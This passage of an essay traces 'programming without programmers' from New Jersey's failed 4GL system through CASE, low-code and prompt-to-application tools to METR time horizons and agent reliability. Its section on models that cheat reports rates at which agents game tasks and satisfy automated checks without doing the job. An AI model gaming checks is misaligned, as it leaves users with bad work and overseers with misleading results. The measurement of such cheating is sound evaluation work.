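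The parties disagreed about whether ADR had advised writing the busiest parts in COBOL. Joseph Farrelly, ADR's director of research and development, testified that ADR gave this advice to Price Waterhouse in late September 1984 and to the state's computing office in October. Singel said that ADR had given no such advice and had only made the remark about terminals. Farrelly's earliest written evidence was a letter of 19 February 1985 to the computing office, which suggested COBOL for some critical programs. He first said that ADR had raised COBOL at a meeting in December, but later said he didn't believe it had.

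Robert Kline, the state's project manager, told the committee that until all of the system was in place in July, nobody in his division knew it would not work. That may be true, but there were earlier signs of trouble. One of his colleagues attended the December meeting, where ADR declined to promise that Ideal could handle the full load. The head of the computing office said that the 1984 tests "indicated caution". On 8 January 1985, four days after the first stage went live, Price Waterhouse sent a letter proposing other ways to launch the system. So before most of the stages went live, all three organisations had reason to doubt the system, and none had evidence that it would work at full size.

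No matter when ADR gave this advice, it was also hard to reconcile with the company's marketing. INPUT recalls that ADR had promoted Ideal as a functional replacement for COBOL, and a customer who believed that would have had no reason to plan for two languages.

The contract led to two official reports in 1986. The New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee issued *Report on the investigation into the contract* in January, and the New Jersey State Commission of Investigation issued *Report of the State of New Jersey Commission of Investigation* in June.

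### How Price Waterhouse and the state repaired it

Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility and assigned about 20 people to rewrite overnight programs in COBOL, starting with the few that used most of the computer's time. Singel gave the example of 100 programs, six of which use 90% of that time. If the team makes those six run five times faster, total running time falls from 100 units to 28 (90/5 + 10). Doing the same for the other 94 would only reduce it to 20. Singel wanted to leave many of the small programs in Ideal because they were easier to change in that language.

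The repaired system was therefore close to the mixture ADR said it had recommended, with most of the system in the 4GL and the busiest 10% to 20% in COBOL. INPUT doubted that this would be enough. It suspected that slow responses had more to do with the database design, and predicted that they would continue if Price Waterhouse rewrote only the overnight programs. INPUT admitted that this went beyond the published facts.

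On 7 October 1985 the state's computing office connected the new system to the old database, so that a police officer's query would also find transactions still waiting for entry. This helped drivers at the roadside, but a similar workaround in local offices caused more errors. The state's Attorney General, Cary Edwards, explained in the New Jersey Assembly Select Committee on the Division of Motor Vehicles' *Public Hearing* (1986) that local offices could issue a licence or registration through the old system without the new database recording it. The missing record then produced another error the next time that driver dealt with the division.

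A year after the hearings on the failure, the file held about a million errors affecting some 400,000 people, and it was growing by 50,000 to 60,000 a month. Staff had been correcting about 5,000 errors a month. Extra people raised that to 20,000 or 30,000, still too few to stop the file growing, and Edwards planned to have 84 people on the job by December. The division had also gone a year without issuing most licence suspensions, about 150,000 of them, because the part of the system that handled violations did not work until Price Waterhouse redesigned it.

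### Experiments with 4GLs, and tools that nobody used

New Jersey is only one case, and INPUT thought poor management would have doomed the project in any language. Experiments had mixed results. In 1985 Elie Harel and Ephraim McLean compared COBOL with a 4GL called Focus and found that programmers were more productive in Focus, though the Focus programs used the machine less efficiently. In 1988 Santosh Misra and Paul Jalics wrote the same small business application in COBOL and two 4GLs. The 4GL programs were shorter, but the advantage in development time was much less clear, and they ran more slowly.

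Both comparisons used small tasks, where 4GLs should do best. Faster computers later made the speed penalty matter less for small systems, but it can still matter for large ones.

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools were meant to help with the earlier stages of a project, which Brooks and INPUT thought more important than coding. Developers drew diagrams of a business's data and procedures, and the software checked that the diagrams were consistent and sometimes generated code from them. Many firms bought these tools but did not use them. Chris Kemerer, in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992), repeated an estimate that a year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity.

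Kemerer attributed the abandonment of CASE tools to the time it takes to learn them. A team's first project with a new tool may go more slowly than it would have without it, so a manager who judges the tool by that project will give up too soon. In *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (1996), Juhani Iivari asked developers about their use of the tools and found that it was higher where managers supported them, developers saw an advantage in them, and using them was less voluntary. Heavier users also reported better productivity and quality. These reports can't show that the tools caused the improvement, but they suggest that some firms abandoned tools that could have helped them.

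### Low-code and Gartner's 70%

The research firm Forrester introduced the term "low-code" in 2014 for platforms that let people assemble software mostly from visual components. To handle returns, the shop's manager could define a table of requests, drag fields onto a form, add an approval step and choose who receives an email. The platform supplies the database, the login page and the servers. A programmer can usually add code for what the components can't do.

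In November 2021 Gartner forecast that 70% of new applications developed by organisations would use low-code or no-code technology by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020. Although 2025 has passed, nobody keeps the census of new business applications needed to check the forecast. The word "use" is also loose, since a large hand-written system with one low-code approval form would count.

Even if the 70% figure were accurate, it would be a poor measure of how much programming the platforms had replaced. Suppose a company builds seven simple forms that take a week each and three large systems that take 50 weeks each. If it uses low-code only for the forms, 70% of its new applications are low-code, but those applications account for less than 5% of the work (7 of 157 weeks).

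Low-code platforms are popular. Microsoft reported in July 2024 that its Power Platform, which includes low-code tools and reporting software, had 48 million monthly users, 40% more than a year earlier. Many of those people presumably use applications and reports that colleagues built.

Controlled comparisons favour low-code for the software it was made for, which consists mainly of forms and records. In *Low-code Development Productivity*, João Varajão, António Trigo and Miguel Almeida (2023) ran laboratory experiments in which developers built a small management application with ordinary code and with low-code platforms. Developers were clearly more productive with the platforms. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of software, or about the years of changes after an application is first built.

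### Where low-code users get stuck

Md Abdullah Al Alamin and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 5,000 posts about low-code platforms on the programming site Stack Overflow. More than 40% of the questions were about customisation, such as making a form respond to what a user does. People post when they are stuck, so the study doesn't show how often low-code projects run into such problems, but it shows that the missing tenth of an application can be the hard part.

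Testing is another weak point. Faezeh Khorram, Jean-Marie Mottu and Gerson Sunyé (2020) examined the testing features of five commercial platforms and concluded that people who aren't programmers needed to be able to use them. A manager who can build a returns form may not know how to check what happens when two clerks approve the same request at once.

Customers also depend on the vendor staying in business and continuing to support the product. Google announced in January 2020 that it would close App Maker, its low-code product, a year later. Customers could keep data they had stored in Google's database service, but they couldn't move their applications directly to another platform and had to rebuild them.

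Like Ideal, a low-code platform can hide decisions that affect speed at scale. The vendor can tune them for typical customers, but customers with unusual needs may have little control over them.

### Where these tools lasted

4GLs were originally meant for reports and database queries, and SQL is still the standard language for querying business databases. Low-code platforms have done well with forms, approval steps and internal applications. The most successful tool for programming without programmers is the spreadsheet. Brooks recommended giving office workers personal computers with spreadsheets and other general-purpose programs and letting them work on their own.

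In all of these uses, the builder usually understands the work and can often tell when a result looks wrong. The data comes in rows and columns, the number of users is small, and a colleague can fix a mistake without a public incident. Most of these qualities also make a task suitable for an unreliable model.

Tools that succeed at one kind of work, such as spreadsheets, tend to spread to work they suit less well. Field audits collected by Raymond Panko found errors in most of the spreadsheets examined. In 2020 Public Health England left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of its daily figures and was late to trace those people's contacts, because an old spreadsheet format could not hold enough rows and nothing on the screen showed that any were missing.

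### From a prompt to an application

Products such as Lovable, Bolt and Replit's agent now produce a working web application from a written description. Lovable, a Swedish company, said in July 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, eight months after its first sales. The shop's manager could type that customers should be able to enter an order number and ask for a refund. Within minutes, the manager could have a page to try.

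Prompt-to-application tools can go beyond the components built into a low-code platform. If the platform has no component for splitting a refund between a credit card and two gift cards, a manager needs a programmer. A prompt-to-application tool can write the missing code. The manager can also take the code elsewhere, which reduces dependence on the vendor.

However, the manager loses the assurance of using a component that thousands of other customers already use. A low-code vendor tests its login page once and can fix a fault for everyone. A generative model writes much of the application from scratch, so small chances of a flaw in each part add up, as they do over the steps of an agent's task.

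Security faults are a good test because an application can look finished and still have one. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, reported a scan of 1,645 applications built with Lovable. In 170 of them, outsiders could access data that should have been private. The applications used an established database service but lacked proper rules about who could read what. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found a similar fault in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said AI had written all the code. The exposed database held 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

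Tested components don't prevent this kind of mistake either. In 2021 the security company UpGuard found 38 million records exposed through applications built with Microsoft's low-code Power Apps, because their owners had not switched on the access restrictions. Microsoft then turned the restrictions on by default for new applications, which protected later customers. A model that generates applications has to get the access rules right each time, unless the company that runs the tool enforces them in ordinary software.

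*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on 200 features from real open-source projects. In its best-known result, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks and secure code for 10.5%. The researchers chose features that human programmers had originally built with security holes, so the results overstate how often ordinary code would be insecure. Even so, a user who judged each feature by trying it would have accepted most of the insecure ones.

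### Does the comparison understate the new tools?

Some people think 4GLs are a poor guide to what is happening now. Matt Welsh's *The End of Programming* (2023) argues that writing programs by hand will mostly disappear. Karpathy said in the 2025 talk that everyone is now a programmer, because everyone speaks a natural language. One of the lessons INPUT drew from the history of programming was that computers could not easily translate ordinary English, but current models plainly can.

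The strongest argument on this side is that a model can help work out what the request should be, while a 4GL could only carry it out. If a shop requests a refund page, the model can ask how to handle gifts, suggest three possible rules and build a draft page for each. This is part of what Brooks called the essential work, so his limit applies less strictly to models than it did to Ideal. The shop still has to choose the rule, and a model that guesses instead of asking may choose one without anyone noticing.

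Karpathy's experience supports both sides. He built MenuGen, an app that shows pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu, by describing what he wanted, and a version ran on his laptop within hours. Adding logins, payments and a public website took about another week, much of it spent clicking through other companies' settings pages. Most of that extra work is accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense, and agents that can operate those services should be able to take over more of it.

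A New Jersey team today could also test much more cheaply. An agent can write a program that imitates 1,000 terminals, run it overnight and rewrite the slowest parts, so clerks wouldn't have to stay until eight in the evening for the test. But somebody would have to ask for 1,000 terminals instead of 150, and a manager building a first application may not know that the number matters.

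## Whether better models will close the gap

Unlike New Jersey with Ideal, teams that build on language models can't expect their choice to work much the same way a year later. A weakness they spend three months working around may be gone by the time they finish, so some product builders advise designing for models that don't exist yet. Sceptics expect the gap between demo and product to last through many more releases, because reliability, checking and organisations improve more slowly than models' best performance.

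### Designing for a model six months away

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in interviews in early 2026 that the team builds for the model it expects in six months. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, advised people whose products barely worked with current models to keep going, because the next models would probably make them work well. Yichao Ji, a co-founder of Manus, wrote in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that if model progress is a rising tide, his company wants its product to be a boat. Manus had already rebuilt its agent software four times.

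A product designed this way improves whenever its supplier releases a better model. A team that has written forty rules for a weak model has to find out which ones hold back a stronger model, as the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed had discovered. Cherny and Weil worked for companies that sell models, so the advice suits their employers, but it could still be right.

The advice also concerns only how much of the agent's work to script. Claude Code still has an automated check that blocks destructive actions, and its makers have given no sign that they expect the next model to make the check unnecessary.

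### What METR's 27 hours measures

The best-known evidence for rapid progress is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each, and runs an agent on every task several times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works.

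In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours, more than three working days. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old tasks.

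Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure was close to her original prediction, although the change of tasks makes the two hard to compare.

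The rate at which time horizons grow is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

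### Why a 50% horizon is not a dependable one

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. The figure doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Cotra found that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's older set that would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably.

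To estimate what a horizon implies at higher success rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves over each additional stretch equal to its 50% horizon, as a radioactive substance decays. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the formula pⁿ from earlier, with minutes in place of steps. The horizon at a success rate p is

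$$T_p = T_{50}\cdot\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

By this estimate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. To be 99% reliable on a 27-hour task, it would need a 50% horizon 69 times as long, or about 6.1 doublings. At METR's pace, that would take 22 months, until about September 2028.

Ord has since revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than late. Hamilton's version raises the ratio in the formula to the power 1/k, where k was about 0.6 for nearly every AI model he examined and changed little as the models improved. Setting k to 1 gives the original formula.

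| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Horizon at 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Horizon at 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Horizon at 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Months until 99% on a 27-hour task | 22 | 37 |

The revision is worse news for product teams, who mostly want short tasks done very reliably. If failures happen early in a task, cutting the task in half removes less than half of the risk. That fits *Humanity's First Exam*, in which strong models failed some questions that take a person seconds.

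METR's own published 80% horizons also tend to be shorter than they would be if the failure rate were constant. The GPT-5 figure comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
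| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

If the newest models' success rates fall as steeply with task length as Opus 4.6's, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of only about two hours at 80%. But METR (2026) explained in a January note that it derives both horizons from a single curve with two adjustable parameters, so an agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level.

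### How little anyone knows about 99%

The 22-month calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the doubling continues, that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, and that a product's tasks resemble METR's. The third assumption has some support, since Ord notes that METR's 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every 212 and 213 days in early 2025. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at the same pace but has not measured them.

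Measuring 99% horizons would take a much bigger test. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, close to the 299 successes in a row that support a 99% success rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The answer depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, but according to Ord they give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. At METR's pace, models would need about 16 months to improve that much. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

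Task length is also a poor guide to how difficult short tasks are for AI agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 23 minutes in the constant-rate estimate falls within this range.

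### How long a constraint stays useful

We can at least use these models to test the advice to design for the next model, under assumptions that favour that advice. The shop's assistant gets 90% of refunds right, and the clerk's check is worth its cost until that figure passes about 99.6%. The assistant's error rate therefore has to fall by a factor of about 22 before the shop should drop the check. If the shop's errors follow METR's trend, that takes about 16 months with a constant failure rate and about 27 months with a falling one.

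Software that takes a month to build and saves money for 16 months is a good investment. A prompt that compensates for one model's tendency to misread dates might be obsolete after the next release, so the shop should spend an afternoon on it at most. The advice to build for the next model therefore suits small fixes better than it suits checks on expensive errors. It also suits products whose users will put up with failures until that model arrives. Claude Code's early users could do so because they were programmers and could see what went wrong.

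### Work that a computer can check

The estimates above assume that models improve at handling refunds as fast as they improve at METR's tasks, but they may not. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. This works best when software can tell success from failure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

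METR's November tests included some of that work. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. METR had too few such tasks for anyone to estimate a doubling time yet.

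Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is partly a matter of taste, as is the standard most products have to meet.

AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three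 hours for this work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

The difference is larger at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. These figures don't describe a fixed set of tasks, because employees choose which jobs to hand over and may give harder ones to better models.

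### Is the gap a delay or a slower pace?

Both sides can accept that models are worse at messy work than at tidy work. They disagree about whether models improve at messy work at the same rate but with a delay, or at a slower rate.

The optimists' best evidence comes from METR's original study, which rated how messy each task was. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success on them rose at a similar rate. If that holds, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which puts real office work a year and a half behind METR's tasks. An agent with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success would reach a full working day in about 18 months.

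Naam found the opposite in OpenAI's figures, where the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart. If the horizon for office work doubled every seven months instead of every 3.6, it would take nearly three years to grow from 16 minutes to a working day, and the gap with METR's tasks would keep widening. Five months at one company is too little to establish a trend. But software could still score METR's messier tasks, so they are also weak evidence of how well a model would help a customer who wants to return a gift.

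### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton tests, in which Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy.

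OpenAI's account of its own work partly supports this. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It also said that overall progress would probably not keep up with the gains in coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still decided which questions to pursue and whether to release a model. A shop will have more such bottlenecks than a company that builds the models and employs experts in using them.

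Gathering evidence is one of them. Suppose the shop pays 30 refunds a day. To support a success rate of 99.9%, it needs 2,995 correct refunds in a row, which takes about 100 days. METR's doubling time is about 110 days, so by the time the shop finishes testing one model, its supplier may well have released another. The shop can shorten the wait by running old requests through the new model, since it already knows the right answers, but that won't show how customers respond to the new model's replies.

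Optimists can answer that organisations change faster when a tool is good enough to make changing worthwhile. Programmers changed their habits within about two years once coding agents worked, but few other kinds of work are as easy to check as coding.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of moving from demo to service. In 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering, while they worked the throttle and brakes. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a year after every entrant had failed. Karpathy had his faultless ride in Palo Alto in 2013. Waymo first opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

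In his 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called this process a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly two years per nine.

Ord's constant-rate model implies the same pattern. For a task of fixed length, cutting the chance of failure to a tenth requires a horizon ten times as long, so each nine takes about 3.3 doublings. When METR's doubling time was seven months, that came to about two years per nine, which matches Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, though probably by coincidence. At the current pace it would be one year, or about 20 months if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. On this view, the optimists and Karpathy agree that each nine takes about as long as the last, and the question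 is how long that is for a given product.

Waymo launched its service before its cars could drive everywhere, limiting it to areas the company had mapped and tested. It added cities gradually and opened freeways to ordinary passengers only in November 2025. Its cars can also request guidance from remote staff when the software has trouble with a situation. Developers of AI agents limit their products in the same ways.

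Driverless cars were still at the demo stage in 2015. Waymo's now give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

But on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. It reported no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not have appeared in the injury figures. A system can be much safer than people by one measure and still do things that almost no human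 driver would do.

The comparison with self-driving cars exaggerates how long most software will take to become dependable. The shop can retry a refund or hold it for an hour so that somebody can cancel it, which a car can't do with a turn. But traffic rules are written down and vary little from street to street, while every company has its own refund policy, with its own omissions.

### Models that cheat

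A more capable model doesn't help much if it takes shortcuts its users can't see. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

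Gray Swan built the scenarios to test safety, so agents probably cheat less often in ordinary work. The differences between models still matter, though. The cheating rates of the two Google models differ nearly eightfold, so a buyer can't judge a model by the company that made it.

Cheating also matters for the advice to design for future models, because an agent that tries to satisfy an automated check instead of doing the job can pass every test and still produce bad work. The 0.8% rate shows that developers can bring cheating down to a low level, which favours the optimists. But given the 62.8% rate, a team can't assume its next model will cheat as little as its last, especially if it switches to a cheaper one.

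### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be repeated measurements of the same kind of real work over several model releases. If the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google double about every four months through 2027, models will have been only delayed in handling messy work, and teams should expect to remove many of their constraints. If the gap between those horizons and the ones on METR's tasks keeps widening, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the chasm, and constraints on open-ended work will last.

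A direct measurement at 99% would also help, since every current estimate at that level is an extrapolation. Companies that run agents without human review could help by publishing outcome figures, as Waymo does when it reports injury crashes next to a human benchmark. If serious errors per thousand unreviewed cases fell steadily across several companies, and outsiders confirmed it, that would be stronger evidence for the optimists than any benchmark result.

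A product team can run a version of this test itself. Suppose a new model in the shop gets 5% of refunds wrong. If the shop's work follows METR's trend, the error rate should be about 0.5% a year later, or after about 20 months if failures come early in tasks. The shop can run each new model on its evaluation set and sort the failures by type. Errors such as a wrong date or a missed order should disappear quickly on either view. The sceptics would expect the remaining failures to be mostly requests that the policy doesn't cover, and the number of those to stay about the same from one release to the next.
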